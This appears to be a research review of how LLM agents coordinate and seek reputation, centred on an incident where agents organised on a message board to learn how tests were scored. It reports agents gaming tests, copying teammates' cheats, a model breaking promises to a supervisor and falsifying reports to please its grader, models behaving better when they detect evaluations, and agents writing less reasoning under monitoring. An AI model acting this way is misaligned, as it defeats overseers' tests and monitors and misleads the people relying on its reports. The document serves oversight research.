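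According to *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), earlier research showed that agents can coordinate when researchers set them up to, but not whether they do so unprompted, through a channel that nobody had presented as a way to communicate. The message board is a very large example of such unprompted coordination, though not a controlled one. The fullest account of how the agents interacted on it is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Two of them work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI studying the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

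### How one agent came to direct others

The agent that founded the board had concluded its task was impossible, and its first message asked for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The founder didn't recognise its own part in this and reasoned that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. Being first wasn't enough to attract a following, since other agents had started a different board five hours earlier and it never became as popular.

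About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger remaining budget, so it could keep working much longer. It told the founder about its budget, asked for the founder's notes and offered credit and collaboration in return. The founder reasoned that the newcomer could "take over research" and sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects.

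The successor therefore started with the results of many hours of other agents' work, and had plenty of time to use them. It noted in its reasoning that too many agents were duplicating work, and that it should find a way to delegate rather than "own everything". It then sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents, which often passed parts of the work on to others. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 randomly sampled agents, 9 had received work from it, either directly or through other agents.

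These figures measure how far the successor's assignments reached, not how often agents carried them out. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* cites Lowe and colleagues, who showed that a message can carry information about its sender without affecting its receiver. Wijk and colleagues describe several agents that took on the successor's assignments, but they don't report how many others refused or ignored them, or whether agents treated requests from less prominent senders differently.

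The successor's share of assignments also fell, by rough estimate from 20% on 9 July to 5% by 11 July. The decline makes sense because other agents had begun to coordinate the Hugging Face project, which had become the largest on the board. One of them, JAN183411, became a coordinator soon after making a technical breakthrough. Another, MARB051, saw a different agent's discovery, left its own project and set up a place on the board to organise the new work. An agent could apparently become a coordinator through its knowledge or spare time, or by being the first to organise the work.

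### Owners, vetoes and promises

Agents developed a few rules to avoid getting in each other's way. An "owner" was responsible for a job or a shared file, and agents used "HOLD" to ask others to wait and "VETO" to block a proposal. In one team, a shared file disappeared while its owner, agent B, wasn't responding. Agent D had a copy but hesitated to replace the file because only B was supposed to write to it. D recalled that another agent in a similar situation had waited before stepping in, so it announced a countdown and replaced the file when nobody objected. When B returned, it thanked D and left D in charge of changes.

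D deferred to B because B was responsible for one file, and stopped deferring when B was absent. That is closer to following a procedure than to respecting a superior. Vetoes worked similarly. When one agent asked the others for consent to email an outside researcher, a single objection was enough to stop it. The rules could also fail. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then went ahead because nobody had replied. Another complained that someone "reckless or malign", in Wijk and colleagues' paraphrase, had changed its team's files despite a hold.

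Agents often appealed to the group as a whole rather than to any leader, and their reasoning referred to "consensus" and the "collective". Some agents that were worried about others' conduct raised it on the board, but none alerted a human.

The group also put pressure on individuals. An agent that ran certain experiments would probably lose its chance of passing its own test, but would give the others useful information. The successor often appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to take part. One such agent, KAM1196A, agreed to an experiment and then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent asked it to "please honor commit", arguing that its own chance had already gone and that the result would save hundreds of others. KAM1196A was reluctant to throw away its remaining budget but decided that "continuity and fairness" required it to go ahead. Wijk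 and colleagues think it ran the experiment, but aren't certain.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), one of the investigators writes that agents pressed each other into such sacrifices "in a very human way". People often keep promises to protect their reputations, and other agents knew about this promise and held KAM1196A to it. But the experiment would probably leave it little or no time to benefit from being known as reliable, so instrumental seeking is a poor explanation. It might have valued a good name for its own sake, but the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues quote mentions fairness, the benefit to others and obedience to the group, but not what anyone would think of KAM1196A.

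The successor's offer of credit is similarly ambiguous, because researchers often make such offers when they ask for unpublished notes, and the model's training data presumably included many examples. The founder's recorded reason for sharing was the successor's budget, not the credit. Nobody has shown that any agent on the board worked harder, or gave anything up, to get credit.

### Signed messages

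Anyone could post under any name, so an agent couldn't be sure who had sent an instruction. On the morning of 13 July, one agent admitted that it had mixed up two names, posted as another agent by accident and set off an action that shouldn't have happened. An agent called CDA23 then announced that future go-ahead messages would need a signature.

The agents used a standard method in which each agent creates a pair of linked keys, publishes one beside its name and keeps the other secret. The agent signs each message with the secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the published one. This proves that the message came from whoever published the key, but not that this agent had used the name before. Nineteen agents published keys within about two and a half hours, and by the end of the day they had signed 429 messages. CDA23 signed 90 of these, while three agents signed one each.

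CDA23 was coordinating other agents when it developed the signature scheme, and Wijk and colleagues believe that the scheme was mainly meant to let agents prove who they were when they told others to proceed, wait or stop. Another agent planned to sign only high-stakes instructions and acknowledgements. These uses suggest that agents wanted others to be able to trust their orders, which isn't the same as wanting others to think well of them. Signatures could still help an agent protect its reputation, because they make it harder for others to post under its name.

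An agent with a bad record could publish a new key under a new name, as with other identities that are easy to create. Some agents may not have checked signatures at all, since at least one appears to have acted on a signed message without verifying it.

### Why agents joined and helped

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the Hugging Face project during its busiest hour for recruitment. The analysis recorded every motive it detected, so one agent could have several.

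| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about how the test was scored | 97 |
| Solutions to their tasks, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever they might find | 44 |
| Assignment by another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the group, or reciprocity | 21 |

When the analysis identified one main motive for each agent, the motive was scoring for about 60% of agents and solutions or records for about 30%. At most a quarter of the agents mentioned an assignment, so orders from leaders can't explain most of the recruitment. An agent that hoped to learn something useful for its own test had a reason to join whoever was in charge.

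Sharing discoveries could also serve an agent's own interests. Many agents faced the same obstacle, and an agent that posted a finding might enable others to produce a general solution that the first agent could use too. Unlike a donor in the donation game, the agent could gain even if nobody remembered who had helped. Explicit trades were rare, but in one, two agents agreed to run the same process for each other.

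Some help is harder to explain this way. One agent arranged to leave information that would reach the others only after its own run had ended, and called this altruistic. Another, which had a very large budget left, worried that an experiment would forfeit its chance of passing. Other agents urged it on, and it eventually decided that the sacrifice was rational because its chance was already close to zero.

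Agents didn't always make the sacrifice. The agent that first proposed one series of risky experiments prepared to run one itself, but withdrew minutes before it finished its task because the risk seemed too great for such a small benefit. By then, several others had read its proposal and taken that risk. If it cared about its standing with them, it didn't care enough to change its decision.

None of this measures whether the agents cared how others saw them. They offered help on a board that other participants could read, usually under a name, and nobody tested whether they would help as much anonymously.

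### A "big man" or a division of labour

Some commentators saw a political order in these events. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes "a sprawling hierarchy" with a "new boss". Policy Tensor's *NO CONSUMER SEEK IDEA* (2026) calls the order a "Big Man polity". In anthropology, a big man is a leader who holds no formal office, attracts followers through ability, persuasion and generosity, and can lose them to a rival.

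The successor fits part of this description. It held no office, it brought useful knowledge, and other agents took on work for it, sometimes at the risk of failing their own tests. Policy Tensor argues that a hierarchy could arise among virtually identical agents because earlier work shaped what later agents could do. The founder's notes are a good example. But the successor also had a much larger budget than the founder, so the two weren't identical in what probably mattered most for a coordinator.

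Policy Tensor also argues that the agents hadn't been trained to accept a self-appointed leader. That claim may be too strong, because an OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that training had taught the agents to collaborate with other agents in some cases. The agents may have treated an assignment as an instruction to follow, whoever sent it.

A big man's followers also support him personally, and he has to work to keep them. The successor's influence seems to have depended more on its projects. When the Hugging Face project began to look more promising, hundreds of agents switched to it, although the successor wasn't one of its main coordinators. The successor contributed some assignments, then apparently lost interest when the results didn't help with its own aims. Nothing in the published account suggests it tried to win its followers back.

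Experiments with smaller teams also suggest that agents can coordinate without a lasting leader. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, studied 707 runs in which teams of agents on one open model shared a forum but had no assigned roles. In 149 of these runs, agents gave at least eight instructions to named teammates. One agent gave most of the instructions throughout the run in only five of those 149.

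Wang and colleagues examined one of the five closely. Eight minutes after a teammate found a promising solution, another agent thanked it, divided up the next steps and went on to direct the team for about five hours. It wrote 31 of the run's 56 instructions, and the other agents followed them. At one point it told the teammate that found the solution to wait, and that teammate's submission rate fell by more than half. The team finished only fourth out of ten teams of the same size.

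In the forum runs on two of the tasks, agents also didn't defer to whichever teammate had the best score at the time. That teammate received 17.5% of the agreements and 17.5% of the rejections. If success had earned status, its share of agreements should have been higher.

Giving an agent a title doesn't seem to make it a leader either. In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) studied 1,902 runs with teams of up to 16 coding agents. They found that telling one agent it was the coordinator didn't make it the centre of communication or reliably improve results. When eight agents shared a task with only four parts, the four without a part sent 62% of the messages, because they had to ask the others for everything. Message counts, which investigators of the board partly had to rely on, can therefore make an agent look more important than it is.

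The evidence favours a division of labour, but it's weak evidence that agents didn't care about standing. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, and status-seeking wasn't one of them. They had little time to read the results of the two searches most relevant to leadership, which covered joint projects and team structures. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, to read the transcripts. The model often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about, and they warn that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

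Analysts could run a better test on the same transcripts by comparing how often agents accepted similar assignments from the successor and from little-known agents. If they accepted the successor's more often even when its knowledge and budget gave it no advantage, that would be evidence that it had status. To find out whether it wanted status, analysts could look for times when it kept control of a project that another agent was better placed to run, even though this set back its own task. The founder did the opposite when it gave its notes to an agent with more time left.

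## Whether the behaviour comes from imitation or from incentives

The successor's offer of credit on the message board could have been a bargain or a phrase learned from human text, and most of the evidence on reputation and status among agents leaves a similar doubt. Suppose an agent gives some of its computing time to a teammate while a third agent watches, but keeps it when nobody is watching. At least four explanations would fit:

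- Script: the model has read many stories in which people are more generous in company, and it continues this one in the same way.
- Payoffs: the prompt says that future partners will see the gift, and the model works out that giving now will earn it more later.
- Approval: training rewarded answers that a person or a program scored highly, and the model now does whatever it expects an observer to rate well, even an observer that can't reward it.
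- Information: the agent has seen teammates give in public and do well, and it treats their conduct as evidence of what works.

The gift is clearly instrumental seeking only if the agent gives it for the payoffs. An agent that follows a script or wants approval could even pass a test for terminal seeking, because that test measures only conduct. The explanation still matters because it predicts when the behaviour will stop. An agent that gives for the payoffs will stop when they end, but one that follows a script may continue until the story it is acting out changes.

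### How the explanations can combine

Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text, mostly written by humans. They then usually train it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), and after that with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more common. The grader is often a program that runs tests on the model's code.

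Imitation can therefore supply a behaviour that rewards later amplify. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this process with an equation borrowed from population genetics. Let π be the share of attempts that show a behaviour and L its log-odds, the logarithm of π/(1 − π). If attempts with the behaviour score g standard deviations above the others, then

rate of change of L ≈ 2 × k × g × π × (1 − π),

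where k is a constant that depends on the training recipe. A behaviour that appears in half of all attempts has π(1 − π) = 0.25. For one that appears in 1% of attempts, the figure is 0.0099, so its log-odds grow about 25 times more slowly at first, even with the same advantage. A behaviour that never appears can't grow at all.

Training can spread a behaviour that the grader doesn't reward directly. In a toy model in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the reward depended only on the quality of an action, but a trait that tended to accompany high quality also spread, while one that tended to accompany low quality declined. Concern for reputation could spread this way if the people in a model's training text who care about their reputations also tend to do careful work. Rewarding careful work might then strengthen the concern for reputation too.

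### Tests that separate them

Each explanation predicts a different response to some change in the experiment.

| Explanation | What to change | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Tell the same game, with the same points, as a different story | Generosity changes with the story |
| Payoffs | Keep the story but remove the later reward | Generosity disappears |
| Approval | Change what the model believes graders reward, and keep everything else | Generosity follows the graders' supposed taste |
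| Information | Keep the audience and rewards, but show that giving has failed for others | Generosity falls |

Varying both the story and the payoffs separates imitation from incentives better than varying either alone. Researchers could describe a donation game as neighbours sharing tools or as traders on an exchange, and run each version with and without future partners. An agent that follows only the story might give 70% of the time as a neighbour and 30% as a trader, with or without future partners. One that follows only the payoffs might give 70% of the time with future partners and 20% without, in both stories. If an agent responds to both, how often it gives will depend on the story and on whether it has future partners.

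Two other changes can help test whether the agent is following a script. Researchers can replace familiar terms, for instance by calling a reputation score "blue units" and explaining exactly what the units do. They can also remove the persona, so that the agent is no longer playing a person with a job and a past. An agent that follows payoffs should behave the same way after either change, provided it understands the new wording.

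Comparing versions of one model from different stages of training can show when a behaviour appears. If the base model, which has learned only to continue text, already gives more in public, then human text is probably enough to explain it. If the difference appears only after reinforcement learning, the rewards in training probably created or strengthened it. Jung and colleagues found more image concern in reasoning models than in instruction-tuned ones, but the two groups came from different model families, so their training differed in many other ways.

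### Stories and payoffs in social games

Some of the experiments on social games made one of these changes, though usually for another purpose. The story clearly affects how models respond. Pires and colleagues' models judged the same refusal differently when its setting changed, and Barkett's agents deferred to rank much more when the prompt described rank more bluntly. Neither result came from payoffs, because the agents had no points to win.

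The best evidence for incentives comes from Zhu and colleagues' gossip game, in which most models gave only when the game had no fixed end. Imitating people who are generous in front of others wouldn't explain that pattern, but imitating game theory textbooks might, especially as the agents were prompted to care only about their own payoff. A model can also learn from human text how to calculate payoffs, so imitation and incentives aren't strict opposites.

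Stated payoffs can also weaken a social habit. Chen's agents favoured their own group much less once they could keep points for themselves. But Tewolde and colleagues' agents ignored their records in the traveler's dilemma, where a bad record should have hurt them most. Payoffs seem to explain the behaviour best when the prompt states how a good record leads to a reward, as Zhu and colleagues' prompts did.

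Zhu and colleagues also partly tested symbols by replacing written gossip with a 1 or a 0. Cooperation fell in several models, even when the prompt explained the numbers. The wording may have had some effect, but full messages also carry more detail, so a fair test of wording would need symbols that convey the same information as the sentences they replace.

Fashions can spread without familiar brands or personas, as they did with Cross and colleagues' invented goods and the usernames on the public wiki. A persona can still affect what spreads.

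### What reinforcement learning adds

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) compares models before and after reinforcement learning in a simple single-player game. An agent could keep using a key, which usually worked, or switch to a hammer. The base models' choices largely matched those in their training text. Reinforcement learning then moved the models towards the better choice where habit and evidence conflicted. When 1 in 23 decisions in the text was a switch to the hammer, 9 of 10 runs with small groups of attempts learned to switch, and reinforcement learning closed 83% of the gap to the best possible strategy.

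When the switch was rarer, however, reinforcement learning strengthened the old habit and left the models worse off. If the same holds in social games, rewards would more easily teach a model to protect its reputation where human text already contains many examples of doing so. People often write about keeping promises and returning favours, but presumably much less about naming low numbers to punish a cheat in the traveler's dilemma.

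*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies approval more directly. It defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that the model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. This is hard to detect because a model that serves its users and one that serves its grader behave identically whenever the grader rewards what users want. Asking the model or stating a preference in the prompt doesn't help much, since a capable model may recognise the test.

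Their method has three steps:

1. They write thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority prefers the opposite. For example, the grader might like single quotation marks in code while users like double ones.
2. They train one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
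3. They give both copies ordinary tasks that don't mention the preferences, and measure how far the copies' behaviour differs.

The method needs a second authority because, in early trials with only one, models inferred that the other authorities probably liked the same things. The researchers also tried the method on models they had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified the right authority, although the model trained to please users sometimes appeared to favour the grader.

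They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The increase was clear in two of the four main tests, and results were mixed in the other two.

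In one of those tests, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, then found that it couldn't finish its task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each column, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
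| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task multiplied the odds that the model would break a promise by about 2 in the early version and by nearly 70 in the late one. The model showed a similar pattern in a second test, where it could falsify a report. The late version still usually kept its word when it believed that the grader valued honesty.

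Not every model changes in this way. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried the method on versions of Olmo 3, an open model, from before and after its reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. Models may differ in how much reinforcement learning they receive and in how well they understand that a grader exists. Olmo 3 would also be a good choice for comparing training stages in a donation game, because anyone can download the versions.

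### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a mathematical framework for why traits become more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that if developers spread a fixed amount of computing power over more varied tasks, training will favour strategies that work across many of them, such as working out what the grader rewards.

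If a model makes 10,000 attempts spread over 10 kinds of task, it gets 1,000 attempts at each kind, which may be enough to learn a special trick for every one. With 1,000 kinds, it gets only 10 attempts at each, so a trick that works on only one kind of task has little chance to develop. But "find out what the grader checks, then satisfy it" can earn a reward in all 10,000 attempts. In *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, reward-seeking also becomes more likely as training becomes more diverse.

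The argument applies to any general strategy. Careful arithmetic and reading the instructions twice also help with many tasks, so varied training should favour them too. Whether it favours concern for reputation depends on the tasks. If most tasks end after a single agent works on one problem, no peer will remember how it behaved. If developers increasingly train agents in lasting teams, where a trusted agent gets more help and scores better, concern for reputation could become such a strategy.

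### The gap between a grader and a peer

A model that tries to please its grader doesn't necessarily seek status among its peers. A grader scores the model's output, and during training that score changes the model. A peer usually doesn't score the output or change the model, but its opinion of the agent affects how it treats the agent. Reputation also requires a lasting name and record, which an agent doesn't need in order to please a grader.

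Satisfying a grader can conflict with building a good reputation, as it did in the promise test. The late version of o3 broke its promise to a supervisor because it believed the grader would reward this. An agent that cared about being known as reliable would have had a reason to keep the promise, or at least to explain why it couldn't. Training models to satisfy graders could therefore make them worse partners.

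Approval-seeking would explain status-seeking only if it extended from graders to peers. Højmark and colleagues' results show little sign of a general tendency to please, because the o3 versions' choices between users, leadership and the EU law changed much less over the training run than their choices involving the grader. However, none of these authorities was another agent. Researchers could adapt the method by teaching one copy of a model that its grader prefers short reports while its teammates admire long ones, and teaching a second copy the reverse. Adding a third authority, such as users, could then show whether teammates' admiration affects the copies' choices when the grader has no preference.

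Agents that seem concerned about an audience may sometimes be concerned about a grader. This could explain why a later evaluation affected GPT-5.1's votes more than a named ballot did in Bito and colleagues' study. Agents that treat every observer as a possible grader would show concern for their image in many experiments without seeking their peers' respect.

Even when a model sides with the grader, its ultimate goal remains unclear. Højmark and colleagues' test can't distinguish models that seek reward for its own sake from models that seek it for another purpose, such as avoiding changes to their goals. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several other motives similar to reward-seeking are about as plausible. Results from training on coding tasks may also carry over poorly to social interactions. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, two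 models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also cheated on unfamiliar ones, but sometimes ignored shortcuts that seemed obvious to the researchers.

### When a teammate's cheat spreads

Peers can influence an agent strongly without having any status. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade code written specially to pass the tests and told agents to report a problem they couldn't solve as specified. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' code, with each submission usually labelled "accepted" or "rejected".

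Most of the 17 experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheating accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid then ran separate experiments that varied what agents saw.

| What Vaid added or changed | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests | 6% | 44% |
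| A working cheat with no author | 7% | 20% |
| Six honest teammates whose code had failed | 0% | 14% |
| A teammate as the cheat's author, instead of the agent itself | 86% | 100% |
| A message from the cheater recommending the cheat | 64% | 63% |
| A message from an honest teammate warning about the faulty test | 64% | 21% |
| A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |

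The information explanation fits most of these results. Cheating increased after six honest teammates failed. The agents had no cheater to imitate or please, but the failures were evidence that honest code was unlikely to pass. The sentence about acceptance had a large effect even with an empty record, although the agents in that comparison also differed in whether they worked alone or in teams. The cheater's recommendation had no effect beyond that of the code itself, whereas a warning with new information about the test had a large effect.

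Who wrote the cheat mattered less. Naming an accepted teammate as the author of the anonymous code didn't change how often agents copied it. They copied a teammate's cheat somewhat more often than one presented as their own earlier attempt, so there may be a small social effect. But the teammates had no rank, and the agents couldn't win their respect by cheating. To test for an effect of status, Vaid could keep the code and its label the same and change only the author's seniority.

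Information about what works can't fully explain why the cheat spread, because the same cheat spread less when the record listed it as rejected, even though the code still showed how to pass the faulty test. Agents often wrote that earlier acceptance made the approach permissible, so they may have treated the label as permission, much as people break a rule more readily after seeing others get away with it. Training also matters. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time.

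The effect was also mostly confined to a single conversation. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted earlier in the same conversation cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed, with rates of 39% and 32%. This looks more like a response to what was in the prompt than a lasting change in the agents' preferences.

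Peer influence is harder to measure outside experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that the OpenAI agents probably found their message board because they were already looking for ways to cheat. The board may have given them better methods and more excuses without changing their aims much.

### How well each explanation fits

In the table, "yes" means that the explanation predicts the finding by itself, "partly" that it needs a further assumption, and "no" that it predicts something else or gives no reason to expect the finding. The script explanation gets only "partly" for the gossip game because it predicts the finding only if the agents were following a textbook. The payoff explanation gets a "yes" for Moltbook because the agents' usual instructions promised no reward for karma. Several explanations can predict the same finding.

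| Finding | Script | Payoffs | Approval | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most models gave under gossip only when the game had no fixed end (Zhu and colleagues) | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| A public record made no visible difference in the traveler's dilemma (Tewolde and colleagues) | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Past favours changed public positions without any promise of more (Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues) | Yes | No | Partly | No |
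| Agents deferred to a stated rank (Barkett) | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Invented luxury goods spread after dates (Cross and colleagues) | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Posts didn't move towards what had won upvotes (Li, Li and Zhou) | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Agents joined the Hugging Face project mainly to learn about scoring (Wijk and colleagues) | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Later versions of o3 sided more with the grader (Højmark and colleagues) | No | No | Yes | No |
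| Agents copied a teammate's accepted cheat (Vaid) | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |

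## What this means for people who oversee agents

People who oversee agents can act on some of these findings without knowing which explanation is right. If an agent behaves better in front of an observer, its behavior there is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. If it tends to side with a senior colleague, its agreement adds little to what the colleague has already said. Overseers can also try to use reputation by scoring agents and giving more work and access to those that score well.

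### What a clean test record is worth

Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 90% chance that a new agent always behaves well and a 10% chance that it behaves well only when it recognises a test. If the agent recognises every test, it will pass them all in either case, so the overseer's estimate should stay at 10% even after a thousand passes.

Suppose that a conditional agent mistakes one test in five for real work, and misbehaves in a tenth of those. It fails 2% of all tests, so its chance of passing 100 in a row is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%. After 100 passes, the overseer's estimate of the probability that the agent is conditional should fall from 10% to about 1.5%. If the agent mistakes only one test in 100 for real work, the same 100 passes lower the estimate only to 9.1%, and the overseer would need about 2,000 passes to reach 1.5%. Making tests harder to recognise can therefore help more than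 running more of them.

Current models are fairly good at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on transcripts from tests and from real use, and estimated how often each model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 50%, and the models ranged from 76% to 89%. In each of the three closed families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), the newest model did best.

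This measures whether models can tell tests from real work, and the evidence on whether they act on the difference is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' conduct in safety tests with their conduct in similar real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct aim or a wrong one shifted its results substantially, in opposite directions. So a test can also make an agent look worse than it is, perhaps because the agent tries to satisfy a test it has misunderstood.

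One recent model did react to a simple notice. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the notice, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result may not conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's.

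Anthropic has used tools that read its models' internal states to look for signs that awareness of a test affects their behavior. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic found that this awareness shaped some choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic reported neither the size nor the direction of the effect, so readers can't tell how far to discount the audit. In its guidance, Anthropic asks Claude to behave "consistently, whether or not you think you’re being tested or observed".

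An earlier experiment suggests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it suspected a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes how Anthropic weakened some of the internal features that the model associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being in a test less often and misbehaved more, though weakening those features may have affected it in other ways too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model it was testing seemed to recognise the evaluation.

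Most of this concerns graders, but a similar problem arises among peers when agents care about how they look to each other. An agent that shares generously on a public log may not do so in a private exchange.

### Watching agents at work

Overseers also monitor agents in real use, often with a second model that reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well an overseer can use such evidence to tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

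*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make AI models easier to monitor were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". Broadly, newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and they have more control over what they write. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more intelligent, though they call their measures imperfect.

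Being watched can also change the evidence agents leave. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that OpenAI found agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they knew they were being monitored. It adds that the institute still considers monitoring useful, especially when misconduct is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning.

Developers have tried to make tests more realistic by basing them on real use. OpenAI takes recent conversations with users, removes identifying details and has a new model continue them, so that the test looks like ordinary work. OpenAI has also built tests from incidents in which its agents misbehaved, and found that models that improved on those tests behaved more safely in real use. This is much better evidence that the tests predict real behavior than a high score alone.

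An overseer with fewer resources could give an agent the same routine tasks with and without a notice that someone will review the results. If the agent does clearly better work with the notice, that work doesn't represent the rest, and the overseer should check randomly chosen tasks that carried no notice.

### Three reviewers who may count as one

Many teams use agents to check other agents' work. Suppose three reviewers each catch a given error 80% of the time, and one objection is enough to stop the work. If they judge independently, all three miss the error in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of cases. If the second and third always copy the first, they all miss it in 20% of cases, the same as one reviewer working alone.

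Even occasional copying lets more errors through. If the second and third reviewers each copy the first a tenth of the time and otherwise judge independently, the team misses 0.2 × 0.28² = 1.6% of errors, about twice as many as with no copying. If they copy half the time, it misses 7.2%.

If two of the three reviewers must object before the work stops, independent reviewers let 10.4% of errors through. Much of the benefit of independence therefore depends on stopping the work when only one reviewer objects. But that rule also causes more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 5% of good work, three independent reviewers will hold up 14% of it.

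Three reviewers that are copies of one model may also miss the same errors without reading each other's verdicts, because they can share a blind spot. An overseer can check for both copying and shared blind spots by planting harmless errors in the work. If each reviewer misses 20% of them and all three miss the same 8%, their misses are far from independent. Repeating the check with each reviewer's verdict hidden from the others would show how much of the overlap comes from copying.

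### Whether reviewers judge the work or its author

An AI reviewer may defer to the author instead of to another reviewer. Lower-ranked agents were somewhat more likely to comply with a superior's unsafe request, and an author's rank can affect the scores AI reviewers give.

In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) had nine models review 252 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, changing only the stated author. The table covers papers the conference had accepted and compares the scores each paper received when its stated author was from a highly ranked university and from a lower-ranked one.

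| Reviewing model | Highly ranked university scored higher | Lower-ranked university scored higher | Same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7% | 1.1% | 97.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.3% | 6.2% | 78.5% |
| QwQ 32B | 22.7% | 9.8% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2% | 7.4% | 67.4% |

Most scores didn't change, but the changes usually favoured the more prestigious university. Nearly all the models also scored senior researchers above undergraduates more often than the reverse, and all of them favoured authors with 100 major publications over authors with none.

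The researchers also averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, because a model that gives a paper 6 out of 10 may have given 7 almost the same probability. By this measure, Ministral 8B favoured the highly ranked university in 68.6% of comparisons and the other in 26.6%, although its final scores were the same 94.2% of the time. The lean is consistent but could be tiny, since these percentages count a difference of 0.01 the same as a whole point.

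These were small or older models judging human authors. An equivalent test for agents would attribute the same code to a "chief architect" agent in one run and a "trainee" agent in another. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) found a similar bias in human reviewers, who rated identical code as less readable and less secure when its stated author was junior. They wrote about as many comments either way, so an overseer who only counted comments would have missed the bias.

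Blind review, in which the reviewer isn't told who the author is, removes this influence if nothing in the work gives the author away. But hiding the name isn't enough when agents review their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate actions such as code changes. The action appeared either in the model's own earlier turn in the conversation or in a new conversation, where a user presented it. Models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it was in their own turn. Simply telling a model that it was the author had little effect.

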